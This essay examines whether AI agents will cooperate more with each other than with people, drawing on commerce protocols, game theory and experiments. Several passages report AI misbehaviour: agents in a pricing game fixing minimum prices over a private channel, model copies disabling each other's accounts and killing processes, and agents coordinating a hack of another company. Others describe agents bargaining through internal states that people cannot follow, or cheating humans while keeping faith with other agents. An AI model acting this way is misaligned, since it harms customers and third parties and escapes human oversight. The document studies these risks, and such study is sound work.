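# Whether AI agents will cooperate more readily with each other than with humans

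## What the claim says and the terms it uses

AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as sending messages, buying things or running code. As companies give agents more work, agents deal with each other more often. Some writers on AI safety argue that agents will cooperate more readily with each other than with humans because they share protocols, work at the same speed and can inspect or copy one another. If so, people could be left out of an economy that agents run largely among themselves.

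An ordinary purchase shows how this might start. A firm's AI purchasing agent needs to order 10,000 cardboard boxes, and two suppliers can fill the order. One has an AI sales agent, which answers within two seconds with a price of $5,000, a stock count and a delivery slot. The other has a human sales manager, who will reply by email tomorrow and, going by past orders, will ask $4,900. But waiting a day would cost the buyer $300 in idle packing staff, raising the total to $5,200, so the purchasing agent orders from the first supplier. Nobody programmed it to avoid people, and it would have chosen the second supplier if the manager had been able to answer as quickly.

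The $300 is a *transaction cost*, which is the cost of finding a partner and of negotiating, checking and enforcing a deal, apart from the price. Wei Dai's mailing-list post *trade or merge?* (2008) began much of this discussion. Dai's transaction costs included bargaining, contract enforcement and the opportunities that parties miss when one knows more than the other. The sales manager's case is an example of *exclusion*, which means that people miss deals they would have joined if dealing with them cost no more than dealing with machines.

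The case is close to current practice. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), a trade-press report, describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Some agents may also overvalue speed. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, Magentic Marketplace, in which AI shopping agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that a fast response gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did. With such a buyer, the sales manager would lose the order even if waiting did the buyer no harm. Automated buying need not have this bias, though. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose among Amazon sellers who differed in price, delivery time and ratings, and concluded that designers could build agents that serve the shopper better than the platform's own ranking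 does.

Each agent in the example acts for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. The buying firm and the first supplier are both principals, so people own both sides of the deal and keep the gains. The deal favours the supplier with an agent over the one without. Having an agent is only partial protection, however. In the simulated consumer sales of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), users with weaker agents lost significant money to users with stronger ones, and *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) warns that wealthier people and companies may have better agents.

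A deal can also harm a *third party*, someone it affects who had no part in making it. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game the company ran with three to eight profit-maximising agents that had identical costs. When the agents had a private channel between them, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. In a real market, the third party would have been their customers, who would have paid higher prices.

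The claim bears on how safe a *multipolar scenario* would be, meaning a future with many powerful AI systems, none of which controls the rest. In a unipolar scenario, a single system dominates. *The Polarity Problem* suggests that multipolar outcomes are likely to be safer for humanity. One reason for thinking so is an analogy with constitutional checks and balances. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems would hold each other in check as the branches of the US government do. In a response to the book, *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the blogger Peter McCluskey points out that this arrangement works only because politicians have a limited ability to collude. If AI systems can strike bargains with one another much more easily than with people, having many of them may protect people less than the analogy implies.

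### The prisoner's dilemma

Researchers usually measure cooperation with a game, most often the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can see the other's choice beforehand. The payoffs here are the usual textbook ones, which also appear in Runestone Academy's *What Makes a Prisoner’s Dilemma?*:

| | Player B cooperates | Player B defects |
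|---|---|---|
| **Player A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **Player A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A earns more by defecting in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that the dilemma requires only that the payoffs have the right order: the lone defector's must be highest, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then the lone cooperator's. Many authors add that mutual cooperation should give each player at least the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking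 turns to exploit each other. A *social dilemma* is any game in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, and the prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case.

Trade often has this structure. The box supplier could save money by sending thinner cardboard, and the buyer could save money by not paying. Each is tempted to cheat whatever the other does, yet both prefer an honest sale to no sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that any market for mutually beneficial exchange must overcome or avoid the dilemma. People manage with reputations, courts and repeat business. These supply *commitment*, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off.

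Real traders can also walk away, and the encyclopedia describes a version of the game that allows for this. A player who opts out gets a payoff between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation, taken here to be 2. Suppose an agent always deals honestly, and its partner does the same with probability *p*. Dealing earns the agent 3*p* on average, minus a transaction cost *c*, so it should deal only when 3*p* − *c* is greater than 2. In an invented example, a deal with an AI partner that is 95% reliable and has a transaction cost of 0.1 is worth 2.75. A deal with a human who is 85% reliable and has a transaction cost of 0.6 is worth 1.95, so the agent walks away. If the human's transaction cost fell to 0.1, the deal would be worth 2.45 and the agent would accept it. The human is fairly trustworthy and loses the deal only because of the transaction cost. Distrust could have the same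 effect with no transaction cost, since a deal with *p* = 0.65 and *c* = 0 is also worth 1.95.

### The argument in five premises

Different authors stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs:

1. AI agents can deal with each other more cheaply than with people.
2. They can make promises to each other that people can neither check nor match.
3. They in fact direct their cooperation towards each other.
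4. The resulting deals pass people by or cost them something.
5. At scale, people lose influence over their future.

Premises 1 and 2 are about ability, and the arithmetic above suggests that either alone could sway an agent's choice of partner. Premise 2 depends on *legibility*, meaning how well one party can predict what another will do from its code, reasoning or record. A capable agent might read another agent's code and conclude that it will keep its word. A person may be unable to follow that code, and has no code for the agent to read. People may also be less precise than machines come to expect. McCluskey wonders whether AIs would become reluctant to make contracts with a human who had missed a deadline by five seconds.

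Premise 3 is about how agents behave, and being able to cooperate does not guarantee that they will. McCluskey infers behaviour directly from ability, reasoning that better tools for cooperation seem likely to mean that AIs cooperate more with each other than with humans. That is plausible, but fast, low-effort communication also makes threats and fraud easier. We need to observe agents to find out whether they use their tools to cooperate, and with whom.

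The price-fixing and the lost box order each illustrate one half of premise 4. In many deals between machines, however, the principals would gain and nobody else would be worse off. So the premise has to be about how common the harmful deals are and how much people lose from them.

There is a further gap before premise 5, because losing sales is much less serious than *disempowerment*, humanity's lasting loss of the ability to steer its own future, whether sudden or gradual. People could also lose work or influence to AI for reasons unrelated to how well AI agents cooperate with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* considers an agent economy that directly displaces human jobs, which could happen even if each agent replaced one worker and never communicated with another agent. Evidence that people are losing work or influence therefore gives this argument little support unless dealings between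 AI agents contributed to the loss.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss this subject tend to confuse three claims: that AI systems can cooperate easily, that they prefer AI partners, and that they cooperate well with everyone. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

Some of Anthropic's experiments show agents failing to benefit from the ability. In one, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their scores. In another, three copies of one model were told to convert the same program into three different programming languages, and at first none knew about the others. They worked at the same speed and could leave each other notes in shared files, but they still disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to kill each other's processes.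 The outcome varied by model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The older models had much the same means of reaching an agreement but used them far less.

Agents may help each other without any particular fondness for AI partners. In *Help peer*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke discusses a group of OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack of another company during an internal evaluation. One agent noted that helping a peer would not benefit its own task, then reasoned that the group might find a method it could use. Goedecke infers that current models do not cooperate by default and help when they expect to benefit. A single note is too little evidence for a conclusion about models in general, but it is a clear case of cooperation out of self-interest.

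AI agents can also prefer AI where cooperating with it is no easier than cooperating with humans. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models pairs of advertisements for the same product, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked which product a client should choose. GPT-4 picked the product with the GPT-4 advertisement in 87 to 88% of valid comparisons. Human research assistants, who did not know who had written what, preferred GPT-4's text only 28% of the time. The experiment involved no bargaining or promises, and neither choice took more effort. The models also had no information about authorship, so they must have been responding to something in the writing itself. GPT-4 is long out of date, and the result is weak evidence of how today's agents choose.

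The clearest example of cooperation with everyone comes from *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026). Gao and Raffo ran five small open models through 100 rounds of the game, with a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for a lone defector, and compared them with earlier data on people. The people had cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% of the time when partners kept changing. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma and Falcon stayed above 87%. Phi cooperated 28% of the time with a fixed partner, well below the human figure. The models could not send messages or read each other's code. The prompt told each model that it was a human decision-maker and did not specify whether the other "player" was a person or a machine, so the high cooperation cannot reflect a preference for AI partners.

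A high cooperation rate between models is thus weak evidence for premise 3, which needs a comparison. The relevant measure is the *partner identity effect*, the change in an agent's cooperation when an otherwise identical partner is, or is said to be, an AI instead of a human. An agent that cooperates 90% of the time with both has an effect of zero. One that cooperates 40% of the time with AIs and 20% with people has an effect of 20 percentage points, even though it cooperates less with both. People can still lose out when the effect is zero, as in the box order, where the purchasing agent treated the two suppliers differently only because their costs differed.

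### Where the idea came from

Dai raised the question in July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Dai suggested that two AIs might find it much more attractive to merge, replacing themselves with one system that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. A whole society of AIs might then merge voluntarily into one. That September, Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) added that two AIs that are rational by the standards of decision theory may be unable to agree on a merged successor that is also rational by those standards. Dai's 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* widened the claim to coordination in general, "at lower cost and greater scale" than humans manage, and discussed what it would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that humans could live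 comfortably under the laws that AIs use to keep peace among themselves, but Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need such laws. In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* predicted that superintelligent systems would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, and McCluskey's more tentative essay followed a month later. In December 2023 Thane Ruthenis's *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argued that the conclusion does not depend on merging or on reading code, because powerful parties can talk to each other faster and more often than weak ones can, so the weak "can't get to the negotiation table". More recent work deals with systems closer to those in use. A Cooperative AI Foundation report, announced in the foundation's *New Report*, sorts the risks of many interacting agents into failures to coordinate, conflict and collusion. By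 August 2026 Anthropic expected some institutions to become agent-only because agents would outcompete people on speed or cost.

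## Shared protocols and speed: why dealing between machines is cheap

Premise 1 is that dealing with each other can take AI agents less time and effort than dealing with people. Shared protocols are one reason to expect this. A protocol is a set of rules for the content and order of messages, and it lets systems from different companies work together without custom software. In *Explaining UCP* (2026), Rijo reports Google engineers' calculation that connecting 50 shopping assistants to 50 retailers pair by pair takes 2,500 integrations. With a common protocol, each retailer publishes one description of itself and each assistant needs one program to read these descriptions, for a total of 100 pieces of work.

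By late 2026, several protocols handle different parts of the work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent delegate a task to another. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google launched in January 2026 with Shopify, Walmart and other retailers, covers shopping from catalogue to delivery. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides proof that a user authorised a purchase, and x402 builds payment into an ordinary web request. MCP and A2A, the two oldest, have spread widely among developers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's developer kits, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports growth from about 50 supporting organisations in April 2025 to more than 150.

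### One purchase, step by step

The table returns to the order for 10,000 cardboard boxes. It assumes that the supplier supports UCP, and that the buying firm's agent has used MCP to read the stock database and found that boxes are running low. It compares what happens next with a first order between two small firms that use only people. The human times are rough estimates.

| Step | What the agents use | What people do instead | Time for people |
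|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | UCP profile or A2A card at a fixed web address | Search, phone around, find the right salesperson | An hour |
| Identity | Web domains and signing keys | Look up the company, check its credit | Minutes to a day |
| Offer | UCP checkout session or A2A messages | Email a request and wait for a quote | A day |
| Authorisation | AP2 mandate | Get a manager to sign the order | Minutes to days |
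| Payment | Payment token or x402 | Type in a card number or pay an invoice | Minutes to a month |
| Record | Signed receipts | File the order and the invoice | Minutes |

Apart from authorisation, the agents' side of each step amounts to a few web requests, which usually take a second or so each.

The supplier's UCP profile lists its services, the features it supports and the payment methods it accepts. A supplier with its own AI agent can also publish an A2A card. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the card as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do and how to reach it. The buyer's agent must know the supplier's website before it can use the fixed address, so it still needs a search engine or a directory to find suppliers.

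Each request from the buyer's agent includes the address of its platform's profile, where the supplier can look up who is asking. Profiles can list public keys, which the other side uses to check signatures. UCP also requires platforms to check that whoever defines a feature controls the web domain in the feature's name, but according to the specification, this guarantees "provenance, not trust". In A2A, as Ghumare explains, the caller can see the other agent's card and the progress of the task, but not the agent's model, memory or plans. Neither protocol provides the information a human seller gets by checking a new customer's credit.

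The supplier's server compares the two profiles and keeps the features that both sides support to prepare an offer. The agent opens a checkout session, lists the boxes it wants and gets back a total. In Google's demonstration, an agent orders a $35 bouquet, applies a discount code and receives a new total of $31.50. UCP's *Checkout Capability* requires this logic to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same result. The supplier therefore uses conventional software that quotes a price and does not haggle. Firms that want to haggle can have their agents do it over A2A, whose messages can carry text, files or structured data.

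The agent must then prove that it may spend the money. The supplier signs the terms of the sale, and the agent obtains a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what it may buy and how it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* provides two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees and approves the final order. In the autonomous mode, the user approves limits in advance, such as 10,000 boxes for at most $5,200, and the agent signs the final order itself. The supplier checks the order against the limits. AP2 treats any agent in the chain as a potential attacker and requires the user's consent screen to run without a language model. These precautions are extra work that AI adds to the deal, since the specification treats standard web security as sufficient when both sides are conventional software.

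To pay, the agent sends a mandate to the provider of the buyer's card or wallet, receives a payment token and passes it to the supplier. The x402 protocol is a cheaper method for small digital purchases, such as a single price report. The agent requests the file, the server replies that payment is required, and the agent repeats the request with a payment attached. Circle, a payments company, points out that fixed card fees and account creation are poorly suited to such purchases. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) reports more than 100 million payments in the protocol's first months. Some of these trades were probably too small for anyone to have made by older methods, and if so, they took no business from human sellers.

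Finally, the supplier and its payment processor return signed receipts, and UCP requires a confirmation email. The mandates and receipts show what each party agreed to. AP2 does not cover dispute resolution, so a buyer who receives thin cardboard still depends on the card company or a court. The protocols make it much easier to find a partner, get a quote and check the paperwork, but they do less to enforce the deal.

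Much of this saving does not require an AI on both sides. The UCP supplier runs deterministic software, and Reppel and colleagues intend x402 for "a human, an app, or an agent". The sales manager in the box example loses the order because the firm has no machine-readable prices. The firm could publish some and keep its human staff. This is harder for people who sell their own judgement, such as translators and consultants, because they often have to read a request before pricing it.

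### How many offers fit into one minute

Suppose a model produces 100 tokens (pieces of words) a second, a round figure in the ordinary range for commercial models. It can write a short offer of 50 tokens in half a second. If the other agent takes another half second to receive and process it, each offer takes one second. A person who reads 240 words a minute needs a minute to read a 240-word email. In that time, the agents can exchange 60 offers, or 30 rounds of offer and counter-offer.

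Bargaining is slower when agents reason carefully. If each agent writes 1,000 tokens of private reasoning before making an offer, an offer takes 11 seconds and only five fit into the minute. But people rarely reply as soon as they finish reading. If the sales manager answers after four hours, even the slower agents could have exchanged about 1,300 offers in that time.

Speed matters more when there are many possibilities to go through than when two firms are haggling over a single price, which does not require 1,300 offers. An agent could ask 100 suppliers for quotes, or try many combinations of price, quantity and delivery date, where a human buyer would stop after a few.

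### What fast trading shows

The best measurements of what a speed gap between traders costs come from financial markets. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) studies races on the London Stock Exchange. A race starts when public news changes what a share is worth while an offer at the old price is still open. Fast traders rush to accept the offer, and the trader who made it rushes to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever's message arrives first wins. The study could identify races directly because it used the exchange's message records, which include the losers' failed attempts that ordinary market data omit.

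They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the exchange. The most common duration was 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 20% of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. An average race was worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can move, but the researchers estimated that racing imposes a cost of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or £50 on every £1 million traded. Traders who make standing offers lose money when others trade at their outdated prices, and they recover it by offering everyone slightly worse terms. The researchers estimated that around $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets.

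This study is good evidence that faster traders can profit at the expense of slower ones without cooperating, since the fast traders were racing each other. It is weaker evidence about negotiated deals, because shares are identical, price is nearly the only term, and the exchange's rules reward arriving first. A firm buying boxes, by contrast, can compare quality and wait for a better offer. The slower traders also mostly used computers, so the study compares fast machines with slightly slower ones and provides little direct evidence about people.

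The speed advantage also depends on the rules. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that market designs without these races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. One such design collects orders over a short interval and processes them together. A purchasing agent could similarly accept quotes until Friday and choose the best, which would give the sales manager time to answer, but in the box example each day of waiting costs the buyer $300. The racing result applies best to first-come, first-served sales, such as concert tickets or the last delivery slot of the day.

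### Human approval and its limits

An objection to premise 1 is that people still have to approve purchases. AP2 exists because payment systems are designed for a human clicking "buy", and UCP requires the user to finish the checkout by hand on a trusted screen unless both sides support AP2. Even with AP2, a supplier can send an order back for review. The specification's example is a shop that wants extra verification for orders over $500, a policy that would have stopped the $5,000 box order. A checkout session also expires after six hours by default, so a buyer who needs until the next day to get approval may have to start again.

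Some shops already require human review. In *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, a developer reports that a shop refused to complete a checkout through its software interface and referred the buyer to its website. The developer compared several shops' profiles and found nothing to show which would let an agent finish. An agent may therefore get through most of a purchase before the shop requires a person to complete it.

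AP2's autonomous mode removes much of the delay because the person decides before the shopping starts. It still takes some human time, since each order needs its own approval. If each approval took a minute, an employee could authorise 480 purchases in an eight-hour day. Other designs need less human input. Under x402, an agent that controls a funded wallet can pay without a consent screen. The Model Context Protocol Blog describes a draft extension for file transfers that asks for the user's approval, but uses the agent's policy when no user is present.

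A more basic problem is that the approval comes from the buyer's side. A manager who approves the box order does nothing for the human supplier who was too slow to quote. Consent rules can protect principals from their own agents, but they do little to keep human suppliers from being excluded.

### When speed and protocols do not help

Speed helps agents reach a deal only if some deal is acceptable to both. If the supplier will not sell for less than $5,200 and the buyer will not pay more than $5,000, even 1,300 offers will not produce a deal, though the agents would at least find this out quickly. If the supplier would accept $4,800, a deal is possible, but each side still wants more of the $200 between their limits. Ruthenis argues that frequent contact lets strong parties settle matters at the expense of weak ones, but this too requires the strong parties to have some interests in common.

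Agents also share fewer protocols than the argument implies. Stripe and OpenAI have the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which overlaps with much of UCP. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) describes another, whose developers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a winner, because there probably won't be one. *Agentic Payments Is Built for Agents* (2026), a survey of 33 payment providers in a software directory, found that none published a machine-readable commerce document. Kaushik, the technology chief of the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for online identity, warns of incompatible payment models that each need separate integration.

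I expect this problem to shrink, because software can support several standards at once more easily than a person can learn them. An A2A agent can offer its old and new versions side by side, and UCP can run over either MCP or A2A. Companies also have reasons to merge their standards. IBM folded its agent protocol into A2A in August 2025, and PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols for agents.

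### Language that people can join, and communication without it

Today's agents can bargain in ordinary language, so people can in principle take part. A2A may make this easier because it hides what is behind an address. A small supplier could have a person answer the messages, and the buyer's agent would just have a slower partner. The protocol allows for long tasks, with a notification when something changes, so slow replies don't shut people out, but the delay is still a drawback for the buyer.

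Research on communication without text could weaken this reply. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its internal states, and computes with them before it produces a word. When one model sends another a written message, the second has to recompute much of what the first already worked out. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, paused one model partway through its computation, mixed in the internal state of another and let the first continue. This improved performance by up to 27% over exchanging text and used less than a quarter of the computation.

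Other researchers have passed one model's cache, the stored internal states that serve as its working memory of a text, to another model. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), Fu, Min and colleagues trained a small network to translate one model's cache into a form another could use. This was about 3 to 5% more accurate than exchanging text and about twice as fast. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou, Yang and colleagues had agents share working memory without extra training. The agents ran four times as fast as a text-based team and produced at least 70% fewer tokens.

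In these experiments, the models cooperated on test questions, and the researchers controlled the internals of both. In commerce, a buyer and a supplier would each have to expose part of its model's computation to the other, and both have good reasons to refuse. The buyer's cache might show that the buyer would pay $5,200 for the boxes, which the supplier could use to raise its price. The technique therefore looks more useful inside one company, or between agents whose owners already trust each other.

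The commerce protocols would also keep part of the deal readable. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* requires the supplier to sign a structured list of items and prices, which the mandate must contain. Agents that bargained through internal states would still have to write down what they had agreed, although people might be unable to follow the bargaining itself.

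## Reading code, copying and merging: how AI agents could trust each other's promises

Commerce protocols record each side's promises but leave enforcement to card companies and courts. Premise 2 is that AI agents could trust each other's promises without outside enforcement, in ways that people can't check or match. Agents might read each other's code, count on copies of themselves to choose as they do, or merge into a single system.

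### Programs that read each other

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, players have little reason to trust each other's promises to cooperate, because each earns more by breaking them. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

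The simplest cooperative example is a program called CliqueBot, which Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) describe in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots earn 3 each. A player who submits different code faces defection and earns at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. However, a single extra space in one program ends the cooperation, even if the two programs would always act alike.

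Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more robust program in 2019 and explains it in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). With a small probability *e*, the program cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program and copies what that program does.

Suppose both players submit this program. The first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level, the program has a chance *e* of cooperating outright, which ends the chain. The chain therefore ends eventually, and every program above the last one copies its cooperation, so the two programs always cooperate. If *e* is 0.1, the chain takes nine simulations on average.

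A player who always defects against this program earns 5 with probability *e*, when the program cooperates without running a simulation. The rest of the time, the program simulates the defector and copies its defection, so the defector earns 1. The average is 5*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 4*e*. If *e* is 0.1, the defector averages 1.4, less than half of the 3 it could earn by cooperating. Cooperating earns more than always defecting whenever *e* is below 0.5.

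Occasional cheating is harder to deter, because the simulation will usually show the cheat cooperating. If *e* is 0.4, an opponent that defects at random one time in ten earns about 3.01, slightly more than one that always cooperates. This advantage disappears only if *e* is one third or less. A designer would probably choose a much smaller value anyway, since *e* is also the chance of cooperating with an opponent that always defects, although a smaller *e* requires more simulation.

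Bárász and others described a different approach in 2014, in which a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can act. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that the proof exists. Oesterheld showed that proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, so agents from different companies would not need identical code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) concludes that programs can be transparent to each other in a way humans cannot, so they can cooperate where standard game theory predicts defection.

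These results have limits even in theory. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that Oesterheld's program does not work well with more than two players, because a program simulating several opponents can set off an endless chain of simulations. It also restates the known result that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone. In the box example, readable code could enforce any price between the supplier's limit of $4,800 and the buyer's of $5,000, but it does not help them choose one. If the supplier's program commits to refusing anything under $4,990 and the buyer's commits to paying no more than $4,810, there is no sale, even though both commitments are credible.

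### When agents misread each other

Real agents would have incomplete information about each other. Suppose a reader cooperates only if it judges its partner to be cooperative, and this judgement is right with probability *q*. A cooperative partner earns 3 if the reader judges correctly and 0 if not, or 3*q* on average. A defecting partner earns 1 if the reader judges correctly and 5 if not, or 5 − 4*q* on average.

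| Chance that the reader is right (*q*) | Partner earns by cooperating | Partner earns by defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.71 (5/7) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Honesty earns more than cheating only if *q* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Suppose a purchasing agent reads other AI agents correctly 90% of the time and people 60% of the time. An AI supplier then earns nearly twice as much by dealing honestly as by cheating. A human supplier with the same goals and prices would earn more by cheating, so the purchasing agent has reason to avoid human suppliers. An honest person can expect only 1.8 from the deal, which is less than the 2 for walking away in the version of the game with an exit.

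The same gap can also work in the other direction. If a person reads AI agents correctly only 60% of the time, an agent that cares only about its payoff does better by cheating that person while keeping its word to other agents. A difference in legibility could therefore shut people out even with no difference in speed and no preference for AI partners.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a richer version, with eight short programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. Each program received a signal that removed part of its uncertainty about which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if it was confident enough that it would cooperate with its opponent under full information. When the programs required 80% confidence and the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population in which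 higher-scoring programs spread reached it. Programs that required more confidence needed better information, and those that required certainty cooperated only with complete transparency. The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If that assumption is wrong, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold.

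They also proved that inspection doesn't change the stable outcomes of the ordinary game if each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. This matters for another way of checking an agent, which is to copy it and test the copy. An agent that can tell a test from a real deal can be honest in the test and cheat in the deal.

Today's commerce protocols provide very little to inspect, since A2A hides an agent's internals. Even if a supplier published its agent's code, the buyer would need some assurance that the supplier was actually running it.

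### Language models that play with visible code

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) provides an estimate of *q* for current models. The researchers gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they also replaced every variable name with a random string. Strategies that used chance were harder to predict.

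Both scores are above the 71% threshold, and o4-mini is an old model by late 2026. But each score is an average over all the strategies, so it does not show how often the model would recognise a defector. The programmers also wrote the strategies for research and had no incentive to fool a reader, whereas agents in a market would.

In a second experiment, the researchers had agents based on Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play each other. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match they could read their opponent's previous program. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The researchers also ran a simulation in which higher-scoring types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the agents told not to deceive and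 those told to deceive could survive. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff drove out both.

The agents used visible code less than the theory suggests. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first match, then came to rely on simple rules based on how the opponent had played. Between matches, the agents did keep adapting to each other's earlier programs. But a human trader can also offer a record of past play.

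*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an earlier, less successful attempt to use visible code, a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs did not use it and played at random. In Glass's own tournament, the nine players were short documents in plain English, each stating when it would share a sum equally and when it would keep everything. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' documents and applied the first player's rule to the second. The winning rule was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always keeping everything came last. When two other models judged the same pairs, each agreed with at least 96% of the decisions.

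People could be transparent in the same way by publishing their own rules in plain English. But the tournament also bound players to their rules, because Claude made every decision from the published text. No player could announce one rule and follow another. A shop that promises refunds on its website could still refuse them, so its customers rely on the law or on its reputation.

### Copies of the same model

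Two copies of one model may be able to cooperate without inspecting anything. If they have the same instructions and face the same choice, each can expect the other to decide as it does. Both then get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what its copy will do, and recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes, and recommends defecting because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

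An agent that accepts the evidential argument can have reason to cooperate even with an inexact copy of itself. If two agents make the same choice with probability *r* and opposite choices otherwise, cooperating earns 3*r* on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*r*. These are the same formulas as for misreading, so cooperating again earns more when *r* is above 71%.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether models reason this way. They told nine models how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%, and had them play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. In their written reasoning, these six mostly referred to their own payoff and often treated the similarity score as the chance that the partner would make the same choice. Of the other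 three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, GPT-4o seemed to choose largely at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%.

The models were poor at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when the prompt said that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. In another test, Kundu and colleagues calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing question sets. The same models mostly cooperated when the scores came from personality and moral questions, but almost always defected when the scores came from a very difficult exam. An agent that cooperates on the basis of such a score is easy to exploit, because a person or a hostile agent could invent a high one.

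Copies also have trouble when they need to do different things. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When the goal was to give the same answer as a partner, copies of one model matched 72% of the time and pairs of people 31%. When the goal was to give a different answer, the copies still matched 27% of the time and the people 4%. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found the same pattern in other games, where knowing that the partner was the same model helped only when the two had to match.

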